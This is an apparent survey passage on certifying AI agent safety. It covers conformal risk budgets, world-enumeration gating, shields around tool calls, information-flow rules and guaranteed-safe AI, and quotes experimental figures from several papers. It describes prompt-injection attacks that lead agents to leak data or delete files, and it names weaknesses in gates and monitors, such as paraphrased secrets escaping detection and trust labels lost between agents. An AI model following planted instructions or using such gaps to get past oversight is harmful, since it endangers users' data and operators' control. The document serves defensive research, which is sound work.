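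The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models put the chance of archiving old files at 50, 60 and 70 per cent, and the chance of deleting the backups at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. The imitator then archives the files with probability 50 per cent, never deletes the backups, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If one of the models is right about the human, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so an agent that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the human.

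The copyright algorithm also combines its two half-models by taking the minimum. The imitator asks for help instead of abstaining, and in theory its requests become rare over time. But nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting a handful of trained models where a mistake could be catastrophic. An agent tied closely to human behaviour may also miss strategies better than anything people would try.

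### Choosing the baseline

A baseline must be safe, do the job at least some of the time, and have action probabilities that someone can calculate. These properties are hard to combine. Doing nothing is safe, but it gives sending an email zero probability, and any multiple of zero is zero, so an agent held to that baseline could never send one. Human staff can do the job, but nobody can calculate the exact probability that an engineer would choose a certain plan. The operator has to estimate it from records, which brings back the problem with imitators. An earlier version of the agent provides exact probabilities, but its safety record may be short.

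*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) allows any existing policy to serve as the baseline if its risk is at most some level α, which can be set loosely if little is known. The method caps each action's probability at β times its probability under that policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The paper acknowledges that the resulting guarantee is only as strong as the operator's knowledge of what is safe.

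A relative limit has some value even if the baseline's rate of harm is unknown, because it stops an agent from turning a very rare action into a routine one. But it can't support a safety certificate until somebody measures that rate, which is difficult because harm is rare. If the agent is limited to ten times the engineers' rate, certifying it at one harmful episode in 1,000 requires showing that the engineers cause harm in at most one episode in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 30,000 clean episodes from the engineers, ten times as many as testing the agent directly.

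The longer test can still be the better choice. A company may already have years of records of its staff doing the same work, and the staff don't suspect they are in a test of an AI system. If software enforces the cap on every action, the result also remains valid when the developer replaces the model behind the agent, whereas direct tests would have to start again.

But the records must cover the situations the agent will meet. A baseline may cause harm in one ordinary episode in 10,000 but in nearly every episode where a web page contains an attacker's instructions. A limit of ten times the average rate then gives no protection on that page. For the gravest harms, even a good human record may not be enough. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* remarks that people keep the chance of most devastating events below 1 per cent, and a factor of 10 would raise a 1 per cent chance to 10 per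 cent.

The baseline also has to stay fixed unless someone measures the safety of its replacement. If an operator instead allowed each new version of an agent twice the risk of the previous one, the permitted risk after ten releases would be 1,024 times the original.

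## Conformal risk budgets: stopping an agent at a calibrated threshold

An operator who doesn't know how often a baseline causes harm can work from logs of the agent's own episodes instead. Software scores each action the agent proposes, from 0 for harmless to 1 for dangerous, and stops the agent before the first action that scores above a threshold. The operator replays the logs at different thresholds, counts the harmful episodes at each, and picks the highest threshold that keeps harm within a budget.

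In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved that a small correction turns this count into a guarantee about the next episode. The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. A bad scorer requires a stricter threshold, which makes the agent less useful.

### From 492 logged episodes to a threshold

Suppose the operator has n logged episodes and wants at most a share α of episodes to cause harm. A threshold qualifies if

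(1 + number of harmful episodes at that threshold) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 492 logged episodes and a budget of 5 per cent, the operator can accept at most 23 harmful episodes. The calculation adds one to both the harmful count and the total, so 23 harmful episodes give 24/493, or 4.9 per cent, and 24 give 25/493, or 5.1 per cent. If replaying the logs at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 produces 9, 17, 23 and 31 harmful episodes, the operator chooses 0.6, the highest of the four thresholds that stays within the budget.

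The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next episode, which the operator hasn't seen and so counts as harmful. Someone who could see all 493 episodes, including the next one, would pick the loosest threshold at which at most 24 are harmful. If the next episode is equally likely to be any of the 493, its chance of being harmful at that threshold is at most 24/493. The operator's threshold is at least as strict, because counting the next episode as harmful can only rule thresholds out. A stricter threshold never adds harm, so the same bound holds for the operator's threshold.

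The proof uses exchangeability in the phrase "equally likely to be any of the 493". Episodes are exchangeable, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) defines the term, if every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they aren't independent, since an early ace makes later aces less likely. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the scoring rule also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration episodes. Otherwise a developer could tune the scorer to catch the harm in those logs, and it would do worse on the next episode.

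The formula also limits how small the budget can be. Even if none of the 492 episodes is harmful, the left side is 1/493, or about 0.2 per cent. No threshold qualifies for a smaller budget, so the operator would have to stop every episode before the first action. A budget of one in 1,000 needs at least 999 logged episodes, all harmless at the chosen threshold. The 3/n rule would require about 3,000 because it gives 95 per cent confidence, while the conformal limit holds only on average.

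### A ledger of harm

Some harms take several actions. An agent might read a private certificate, copy a field from it into a note and later email the note to an outsider. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to calibrate a stopping rule against harms like this. Its method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), keeps a ledger that covers every action the agent has executed. The ledger records five kinds of event: leaks of private data, and financial, irreversible, social and security-related actions that carry out an attacker's instructions. An episode has a loss of 1 if any of these occurred before the rule stopped the agent, and 0 otherwise.

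CARB still counts harm that happened before the agent was stopped. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also calibrates on whole episodes, but it sets the loss to zero whenever the system intervenes. If an agent leaks a file in its third action and the software intervenes at the tenth, only CARB counts the episode as harmful.

CARB also never removes an entry from the ledger, because the proof requires that harm never fall as the threshold loosens. Suppose an agent deleted some backups and then restored them, and the deletion was removed from the ledger. A strict threshold might stop the agent before it restored the backups, so the ledger would show more harm than under a looser threshold that let it finish. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that for losses like this, their method can exceed the budget by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026)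 extends the guarantee to such losses if the calibration sample is large enough for the number of candidate thresholds.

CARB's theorem bounds the expected loss in the next episode by α, for any α of at least 1/(n + 1). The bound holds if the episodes are exchangeable and the operator fixed the ledger, scoring rule and list of thresholds before calibration. Actions within an episode may depend on each other in any way. The operator can replay old logs because the gate does nothing until it stops the agent, so the agent's earlier actions would have been the same without it. A gate that issued warnings or asked the agent to try again would change what the agent did next, so the operator would need new logs.

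G-CARB, the graph version, changes only the scorer's input. It links two records if, for example, they share an identifier or text from one reappears in the other. When the agent proposes to send something out, the scorer gets only the records on a path from a private source to that action. If there is no such path, the scorer gets the proposal and the records that lead to it.

This affects the score because the scorer adds up fixed weights. With the weights Yu and colleagues used, an action that sends public data outside the system scores 0.37. If the agent has also read an unrelated private file and the scorer is given the whole history, the same action scores 0.63. If the private data does lead to the outgoing message, the score is 0.99. At a threshold of 0.58, G-CARB would allow the public message, while a scorer given the full history would stop it.

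### What the gate cost on AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works on a user's task while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. They logged 984 episodes from each of two small open models, the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They randomly split each set into equal halves for calibration and testing, and repeated the split 200 times. Without a guard, 13.3 per cent of Qwen2.5's episodes and 22.5 per cent of Qwen3's caused harm.

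As a control, they gave the scorer randomly chosen earlier records, as many as G-CARB would have selected. The table shows the results for this random version, and G-CARB's results were close to them. A completed task is one that the agent finished before any stop, even if the agent also caused harm.

| Budget | Qwen2.5: harmful episodes | Qwen2.5: tasks completed | Qwen3: harmful episodes | Qwen3: tasks completed |
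|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 16.8% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 26.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |

Average harm stayed within every budget, but the strict budgets left the agent little autonomy. With a 20 per cent budget, the gate never stopped Qwen2.5, so the 43.6 per cent figure is what that model achieves with no guard. A 5 per cent budget cut that figure by more than half, and with a 2.5 per cent budget the gate stopped almost every episode. Harm in 5 per cent of episodes would still be far too much for most businesses.

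Part of the budget also went unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that if harm rises smoothly with the threshold, the average loss falls short of the budget by at most 2/(n + 1), which is 0.4 percentage points here. Qwen2.5's shortfall at 5 per cent was 1.5 points, probably because a scorer with a dozen fixed weights gives many actions identical scores, so harm rises in jumps. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a general way to improve any valid rule of this kind, but a better scorer would probably help these agents more.

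The graph itself contributed little on AgentDojo. G-CARB raised Qwen2.5's completion rate by about 10 points at the 5 per cent budget and 3 points at 10 per cent, compared with showing the scorer the full history. But showing the scorer randomly chosen records worked almost as well, because removing any private or suspicious record lowers the score and prevents some unnecessary stops.

Choosing the right records mattered more in tests that Yu and colleagues constructed for the purpose. One had 80 leaks and 240 similar episodes without a leak. Every version of the gate stopped all the leaks. The random version also stopped two-thirds of the harmless episodes and the full-history version stopped a third, while G-CARB stopped none of them. These tests show that the graph can help when an episode contains traceable links of the right kind, but not how often such links occur in real work.

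In a small live trial with Qwen2.5, the gate stopped 22 of 48 episodes that contained an attack (46 per cent) and 7 of 16 that didn't (44 per cent). Yu and colleagues ran the trial only to check that the software worked, and 16 episodes are too few for a firm conclusion. But the similar rates suggest that the gate still distinguishes poorly between attacked and ordinary work, and reduces harm mostly by reducing how much the agent does.

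### Harm per step and harm per episode

Suppose every episode has 40 tool calls, and in 20 per cent of episodes the last call leaks a customer's data. Only 0.5 per cent of all calls are harmful, so the agent meets a limit of 1 per cent per call even though it leaks data in a fifth of its episodes. Adding harmless calls lowers the rate per call further without preventing any leaks.

Yu and colleagues found the same thing on AgentDojo when they calibrated a gate on the share of executed actions that were harmful. With a 5 per cent budget, the gate kept Qwen2.5's harmful actions to 2.7 per cent of steps, but 13.3 per cent of episodes caused harm, the same share as with no guard. For Qwen3 with a 10 per cent budget, the figures were 4.4 per cent of steps and 22.5 per cent of episodes, and the episode figure was again the same as with no guard. This gate also saw only the current proposal, so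 the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibrating on steps rather than episodes. But it does show that a gate can stay within a per-step budget without reducing the share of episodes that cause harm.

Some proposed systems set their limits per action. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a gate for agents that operate mobile phones, and suggests that a user could allow at most 1 per cent of autonomous actions to be harmful. If an episode took 40 taps and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, about a third of episodes would include at least one harmful tap.

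Averaging can understate harm even within a single tool call. In a payment request, a wrong account number matters far more than a badly worded message. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that fields naming a recipient or account made up about 12 per cent of all fields in its data. A 1 per cent limit across all fields could therefore allow an attacker to change about 8 per cent of the recipients and accounts. In one of the paper's tests, a gate with an overall budget of 10 per cent kept violations to 2.9 per cent of fields, yet let through every recipient or account that an attacker had changed.

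They recommend a separate threshold for each type of field, which means each type needs its own calibration data. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set. Under the 1/(n + 1) floor, 22 examples can't support a budget below 4.3 per cent. CARB's ledger has a related weakness, since it gives an unwanted message the same loss as a stolen payment. Separate budgets for the most serious harms would need many more logged episodes.

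### An average over calibration sets

The 5 per cent limit applies to an average over future episodes and all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An operator normally draws one set and uses the resulting threshold for thousands of episodes, so an unlucky draw affects them all. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro calculate in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) that with 500 calibration examples and a target of 10 per cent, the true error rate exceeds the target for 48 per cent of possible calibration sets.

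Statisticians can answer this objection with a stricter correction. If the 492 episodes are independent, an operator who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most 5 per cent can allow 16 harmful episodes instead of 23. Hultberg and colleagues go further with a correction that stays valid however often the operator adds new examples and recalibrates. Both corrections reduce the agent's autonomy, but they give the operator a statistical guarantee about the threshold actually in use.

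### Attackers, new models and undeclared harm

The objection that future episodes may not resemble the logged ones is harder to answer. The AgentDojo experiment couldn't test this, because shuffling a fixed collection of episodes makes them exchangeable.

An attacker can change an agent's behaviour after calibration without changing the task. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models so that a set of candidate answers would include the right one 90 per cent of the time. When the models saw messages from invented colleagues who all gave the same wrong answer, the figure fell to 74 per cent.

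If the mix of tasks changes in a known way, the operator can reweight the logs. When banking apps make up 5 per cent of the logged episodes but 20 per cent of current use, each banking episode gets four times its original weight. Feng and colleagues propose this kind of weighting. Opoku and Banahene give more weight to logged episodes that resemble the current one, and add an alarm that can stop a run early. They also report the effective number of logged episodes behind the weighted estimate, since a few heavily weighted episodes are weak evidence. Reweighting cannot account for an attack that does not appear in the logs.

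Even if attacks stay the same, a limit on the rate of harm across all episodes may offer little protection when attacks are rare. Rahman and colleagues note that the overall rate depends on how common attacks are. If one episode in 100 contains an attack and ordinary episodes are harmless, the overall rate of harm can't exceed 1 per cent, so a gate with a 5 per cent budget could let every attack succeed. Calibrating on attacked episodes alone avoids this, although the guarantee still holds only for attackers who behave like those in the logs.

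The old logs also stop being representative when the model changes. *Conformal Policy Control* limits how far a new model may depart from a trusted one, and uses the trusted model's logs to set that limit. If the new model is three times as likely to take a logged action, any harm from that action counts three times in the estimate. This works when both models' action probabilities are available and the environment stays the same. Otherwise, the operator has to collect new episodes after each update.

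The last weakness, which no statistical method can fix, is that CARB limits only the harms recorded in its ledger. Nobody has independently checked the AgentDojo ledger for errors. It detects leaks partly by looking for exact copies of marked private text, so it may miss a secret that an agent paraphrases. In a constructed test, Yu and colleagues hid both the exact text and the recorded links from the scorer, and G-CARB missed every leak. A human audit could at least estimate how often harm goes unrecorded. If it showed that unrecorded harm occurs in at most 2 per cent of episodes under the gate, adding this to the 5 per cent limit on recorded harm would give a limit of 7 per cent on all harm.

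### Acting only when every plausible world is safe

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, August 2026) is about agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. It considers what would have to be true for an action to be safe, whereas CARB considers how dangerous the action looks.

Suppose an agent has to delete some temporary files and email a colleague to say that it has finished. Its memory supplies a folder and an address. SafeCommit lists the possible situations, which it calls worlds:

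- The folder is still temporary and the address is right, so both actions are safe.
- The folder now holds shared results, so deleting it is unsafe.
- An attacker planted the address, so sending the email is unsafe.

A score measures how badly each world fits the evidence, such as the age and source of each memory. SafeCommit discards worlds with scores above a threshold, which it sets by conformal calibration on past cases where the true world is known. For α = 5 per cent, the true world should survive in at least 95 per cent of cases. The agent may act only if the action is safe in every world that remains. If all three worlds survive, the agent may neither delete nor send. It can run a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder. If that doesn't establish which action is safe, it defers or asks a person.

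The guarantee holds because an action that is safe in every retained world is safe in reality if the true world is among them. An unsafe action is therefore possible only if the true world is missing, which has a probability of at most α. If the system also has a probability β of failing to list the true world at all, the limit becomes α + β, and more calibration data does not reduce β.

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simulator with three to six worlds per episode. An agent that acted on the most plausible world acted unsafely in 41.2 per cent of episodes. With a 5 per cent target, SafeCommit reduced this to 2.6 per cent and completed 97.4 per cent of tasks, using about one check for every two episodes. When they left the true world off the list about 10 per cent of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 per cent, still below the limit of 15.1 per cent.

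The checks account for most of this success. Without them, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2 per cent of episodes and completed 44.7 per cent of tasks. Unsafe actions occurred in 2.5 per cent of all episodes, or 5.3 per cent of those in which it acted. The guarantee covers the rate across all episodes, but an operator might easily assume it covers the rate among episodes in which SafeCommit acted.

In the simulator, every check gave a correct answer and the rules for what was safe were exact. A real agent would have to build its list of possible worlds from messy emails and files, and might leave out the dangerous one because nobody thought of it. CARB doesn't need such a list, but it needs logs in which someone has identified the harm. SafeCommit is better when an easy check can settle the question, because the agent can then finish the task instead of handing it over.

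SafeCommit's limit applies to each decision to act, so, as with a per-step limit, the risk can add up over an episode. With ten decisions in an episode, a 5 per cent limit on each allows a total risk of up to 50 per cent. Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge this and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions. If the total were 5 per cent, each of the ten decisions would get 0.5 per cent. SafeCommit would then have to retain more worlds for each decision, making it harder to find an action that is safe in all of them.

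## Certifying the interface: limits that hold for any model behind a shield

A threshold calibrated on one model's logs is no longer reliable once the company switches to another model, which may happen every few months. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) therefore certifies a shield, software that sits between an agent and its environment and permits or blocks each tool call. The certificate bounds the probability of irreversible harm in an episode for every model that acts only through the shield.

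The shield's guarantee holds whatever the model proposes, even if an attacker has planted instructions in a file the model reads. Similarly, a curator's privacy guarantee covers the procedure that adds the noise, so it holds whatever an analyst later does with the published figures.

### From transcripts to a table of outcomes

A language model's next action can depend on its whole transcript, which includes every instruction, tool call and reply so far. No set of logs could cover every possible transcript, so an engineer reduces each one to a few yes-or-no facts. In Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox there were four:

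- Is the agent in the protected directory?
- Does it have permission to write?
- Has it obtained confirmation for the change?
- Has it already issued a destructive call?

Four facts allow at most 16 combinations, which serve as the states of the system. The engineer also lists the types of tool call. The sandbox had six: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT, which ends the episode and hands control to a person. For each state and type of call, the engineer then lists the states that could follow.

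The logs record how often each of those states followed. If an agent without confirmation read a file 10,000 times and obtained confirmation in 5,000 of those cases, the estimated probability of obtaining it is 50 per cent.

Ordinary logs can be misleading because an agent's next action depends on what has already happened. An agent might stop using a call as soon as it goes wrong, so the number of observations would depend on the results. Baheri and Wei avoid this by deciding in advance how many observations of each pair to use. They take that many from the start of the logs and discard the rest. If a pair has too few, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown.

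### How wrong the estimates could be

Each estimated set of probabilities gets a confidence set around it, containing every alternative within a certain distance. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With n observations of each of R pairs, k possible outcomes per pair, and a chance f that any of the sets misses the truth, the radius is

β = √((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R / f))

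Suppose there are three outcomes and 20 pairs, with 10,000 observations of each pair, and the confidence level is 95 per cent, so f = 0.05. Then (2³ − 2) × 20 / 0.05 = 2,400. The natural logarithm of 2,400 is about 7.8, which makes β about 0.04.

Probabilities add up to 1, so if one outcome becomes more likely, others must become less likely by the same total. The probability of a harmful outcome can therefore rise by at most half the radius, or about 2 percentage points. Even if none of the 10,000 logged calls caused harm, the calculation must allow a 2 per cent risk for each call that could cause it. Over 20 such calls, the allowed risk of at least one harmful outcome is about a third (1 − 0.98^20).

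This is very cautious for rare harms. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 harmless trials of a single call would put its risk below 0.03 per cent. The radius is much wider, mainly because the formula ignores how rarely each outcome occurred, and partly because the radius covers all 20 pairs at once. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 per cent per step would take about 3.9 million observations of each pair. In practice, the shield has to block most calls that could directly cause harm.

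### The worst permitted controller

Baheri and Wei call anything that chooses the actions a controller. To find the most harm any controller could do, they work backwards from the end of the episode:

1. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in a state where harm has happened and 0 in every other state.
2. With one more step left, they take each permitted call in turn and assume the least favourable probabilities in its confidence set.
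3. They use those probabilities to average the risks of the states that could follow, and keep the highest average among the permitted calls.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach the start of the episode.

Suppose a permitted write may cause harm 2 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The risk is 2 per cent with one step left and 2% + 98% × 2%, or just under 4 per cent, with two. These figures assume a controller that tries to cause harm and has an exact model of how the environment responds. A more capable model can't exceed them, because it can affect the outcome only by choosing among permitted calls.

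The theorem states that, with 95 per cent confidence in the logs, the calculated figure is an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm for every controller behind the shield. It rests on four assumptions:

- **Sufficient facts.** The current state and the chosen call determine the probabilities of what happens next. Nothing else in the transcript affects them, and they don't change over time.
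- **Permanent harm.** Once harm has occurred, no later action cancels it.
- **Safe stopping.** HALT always works and does no harm itself.
- **Same response to every controller.** The environment reacts to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

The engineer's list must also include every possible outcome, because omitting one can make the certificate false. Including an impossible outcome only makes the certificate looser.

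A file system meets these conditions fairly well, since it carries out a delete command the same way for any model. People who receive emails are less predictable, and their replies may depend on how a particular model writes. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance halfway through moving a database. The theorem covers an attacker who manipulates the model's choices, but not one who changes what a tool does.

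The operator may use the same logs both to design the shield and to certify it, because the confidence sets describe the environment, not the shield. Conformal calibration requires the operator to fix the scoring rule first. A shield that permits only HALT always meets the budget but is useless. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the calculated risk is within the budget. It prioritizes forbidding calls that add a lot of risk and that the task rarely needs.

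### The price of a guaranteed limit

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to cross from one corner to the other in at most 16 moves without entering a forbidden block in the middle, and 16 per cent of moves slipped. With logs of 12,000 episodes and a budget of 10 per cent, the shield's certified risk was 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. When they repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified figure.

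The certificate was therefore valid but eight times too high, and the shield forbade about half of all state-call pairs. It would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used the observations it discarded.

The original shields, designed to rule out harm completely, can do so without interfering with any agent that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is impossible in general when the risk budget is above zero. Suppose each task involves server A or server B with equal probability, and each server has one command that always causes harm. With a budget of 50 per cent, an agent may use the command on A or on B, but not on both. During a task on A, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done on B. To guarantee the budget, it must therefore restrict the command on at least one server,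 which interferes with some agents that would have stayed within the limit.

A common alternative blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a limit on total risk, because several actions can each pass the test and together exceed the budget.

### A hazard that never appeared in the logs

The sandbox experiment used 4,000 logged episodes of a careful scripted agent. Two sequences of calls could cause harm, such as gaining write access to the production directory before confirmation and then deleting something there. The scripted agent never took either route, so the logs contained no examples of the harm. Baheri and Wei compared several shields built from these logs, with a budget of 5 per cent:

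| Shield | Certified risk | Actual risk with a hostile controller | Share of pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero and certified a system as safe even though a hostile controller could always exploit it. Baheri and Wei's shield treated the unseen calls as unknown and blocked those that could lead to harm. This worked because the engineer had listed harm as a possible outcome. The method can handle a hazard missing from the logs, but only if someone has listed it.

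They then put seven controllers behind the same shield without recalibrating it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent across the controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe.

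That count alone would establish fairly little. By the 3/n rule, 150 clean episodes put a controller's rate below about 2 per cent, and 1,050 put the average rate across the seven controllers below about 0.3 per cent. Those limits also apply only to the tested models under similar attacks. The certificate extends to other models and other planted instructions if its assumptions hold.

The shield affected the three models' work very differently:

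- The 7-billion-parameter model fell for 31 of its 39 attacks when it ran unshielded at the less random setting. The shield blocked the planted delete commands and left its success rate at 55.3 per cent.
- The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. It tended to change permissions too early, and when the shield refused, it went back and obtained the confirmation it had skipped.
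- The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept proposing the same forbidden call, so every episode ended safely with the task undone.

A trusted checker can protect against any model in other fields too, if the rules are exact. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, had language models plan the charging of a battery. One model with 12 billion parameters broke the physical limits in 98 per cent of episodes when its plans ran directly. It never broke them when a checker tested every step and a conventional solver took over whenever a step failed. An attacker who knew the whole system could slow it down by forcing the solver to do all the work, but could not cause a violation. However, few rules about email are as precise as the equations that define a battery's limits.

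### When the summary leaves something out

The assumption most likely to fail is that a handful of facts captures everything relevant. Suppose a call causes harm 1 per cent of the time after one history and 2 per cent after another, and the summary doesn't distinguish between them. The probabilities of harm and of no harm each differ by 0.01, so the distance between the two cases is η = 0.02. Baheri and Wei prove that over T steps this adds at most T × η / 2 to the certified risk. A difference of one percentage point per step can therefore add at most 20 percentage points over 20 steps.

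The operator has to state η in advance, and logs can't prove that it is large enough. Baheri and Wei offer a test of whether a call's outcome depends on the state before the current one. When they removed the fact about confirmation from the summary, the test detected this dependence in four of the seven pairs it could check. It found none with the full set of facts, but it can miss a dependence on anything further back or on calls the logs don't contain.

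A shield also needs to observe the right facts while the agent is running, and *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, September 2026) works out what those are. If the shield cannot distinguish between several situations, it can give a guarantee only if one response is safe in all of them. SafeCommit applies the same condition to its list of possible worlds.

For example, an agent might propose updating a customer's record when either of two servers could hold the master copy. A shield that can identify the master server can send the update there, but otherwise its only safe response may be to wait. Zhong and Zhu tested a case like this and counted the 428 episodes in which the model's proposals stayed within the range they had planned for. With full information, the system completed and verified all 428 tasks. Without information about the servers, it completed none, though it did nothing unsafe. When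 they instead removed the check on whether an update had taken effect, the system completed 410 tasks but could not certify any of them, because successful and failed updates produced the same acknowledgement.

Discarding history can invalidate a shield's guarantee even if the shield still allows for every proposal the model might make. For example, a model might propose deleting a folder only after copying its contents elsewhere. A shield whose summary omits the copying must allow for the possibility that no copy exists. A proposal to delete would show that there is a copy, but only for a model that behaves this way. A shield that relied on that inference would lose the main advantage of Baheri and Wei's certificate, which is that the operator can replace the model.

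### Why certify the shield and not the model

Certifying the model itself would be simpler for users, who could then run it anywhere. But Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent will fail to approve some safe ones. Their proof applies to agents that can run any program and have no limit on time or memory.

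For any method that never certifies a dangerous agent, the proof constructs a safe agent that the method cannot certify. The agent contains a copy of the method and has access to its own code. At each step, it runs the method on itself for a little longer. It acts harmlessly until a certificate appears, and then does something dangerous. If the method certified this agent, the certificate would therefore be wrong. Since the method never makes that mistake, it never certifies the agent, and the agent never does anything dangerous.

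Real agents have limited memory and time, so the question can be answered in principle, but answering it is still impractical. Franco and Gershenson show that a tester who can only run an agent may have to try every context it could encounter. If a context had 100 entries with ten possible values each, there would be 10^100 contexts to try. In the worst case, reading the agent's code doesn't remove the difficulty.

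The theorem rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. Franco and Gershenson state that people may still build safe agents, and that only complete verification is impossible. A method can certify any number of agents designed to be easy to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) reaches a similar result for programs that an AI assistant submits to a gatekeeper. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs indicated that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still aim for a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program.

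A shield uses this freedom by blocking some calls that would have been harmless. It checks a short list of calls with known outcomes and doesn't have to predict what the model will do. That advantage disappears if an approved tool can run arbitrary code. Franco and Gershenson point out that approving a code interpreter in effect approves every program the agent can write for it. In Baheri and Wei's table, a call such as "run this script" could lead to almost any state, including the harmful ones. The shield would have to forbid it, or the operator would have to confine the interpreter tightly enough to make the list of outcomes short again.

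### Rules on where data may go

A few facts about directories and permissions can't show whether an email contains a stolen secret. Rules on data flow deal with this by tracking where each piece of data came from and forbidding certain uses of it outright. One example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but no outside material, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
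2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and files and extracts the information the plan asks for.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The privileged model never reads the database, so the instruction can't add a step to the plan. The attacker might still redirect the message if the plan took the colleague's address from a forged email, but a rule that applicants' data may go only to authorised readers would then stop it.

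If the labels are right and the interpreter works correctly, a forbidden flow can't happen. CaMeL therefore needs no logs, confidence level or risk budget for this guarantee. But it doesn't limit harm that the rules allow. An attacker could still falsify the summary, and a mistaken plan could delete the wrong file if no rule forbade it.

Microsoft's FIDES is a similar system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that, with suitable rules, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark CARB's developers used. Without the rules, some attacks succeeded even though FIDES still hid untrusted text from the planning model. Hiding the text helps the planner get more done under the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that once a planner has read one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards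 counts as untrusted, so the rules would block much of its work. With its rules on and OpenAI's o1 as the model, FIDES completed 16 per cent more tasks than a basic planner.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that software that decides whether to allow each irreversible call before it runs can enforce only rules whose violation is visible at some definite moment. A daily cap on payments is such a rule, but "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" is not, because the confirmation could always come later. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this limit for agents that write their plans in advance, by checking the whole plan before the first call. Ray also notes that a rule against emailing personal information needs a judge to recognise such information, and a judge that can make mistakes gives only a statistical guarantee.

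Even absolute rules can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each ran CaMeL and found that text one agent treated as untrusted could reach another as a trusted instruction. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never when trust labels travelled with the data between agents.

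## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

A shield can protect a file system because an engineer can list what a delete command might do. Nobody can write such a list for medical advice or an email to a stranger, whose effects depend on how people respond. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a research programme for proving limits on effects like these. A "guaranteed safe" system, in their sense, has three parts besides the AI itself:

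- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

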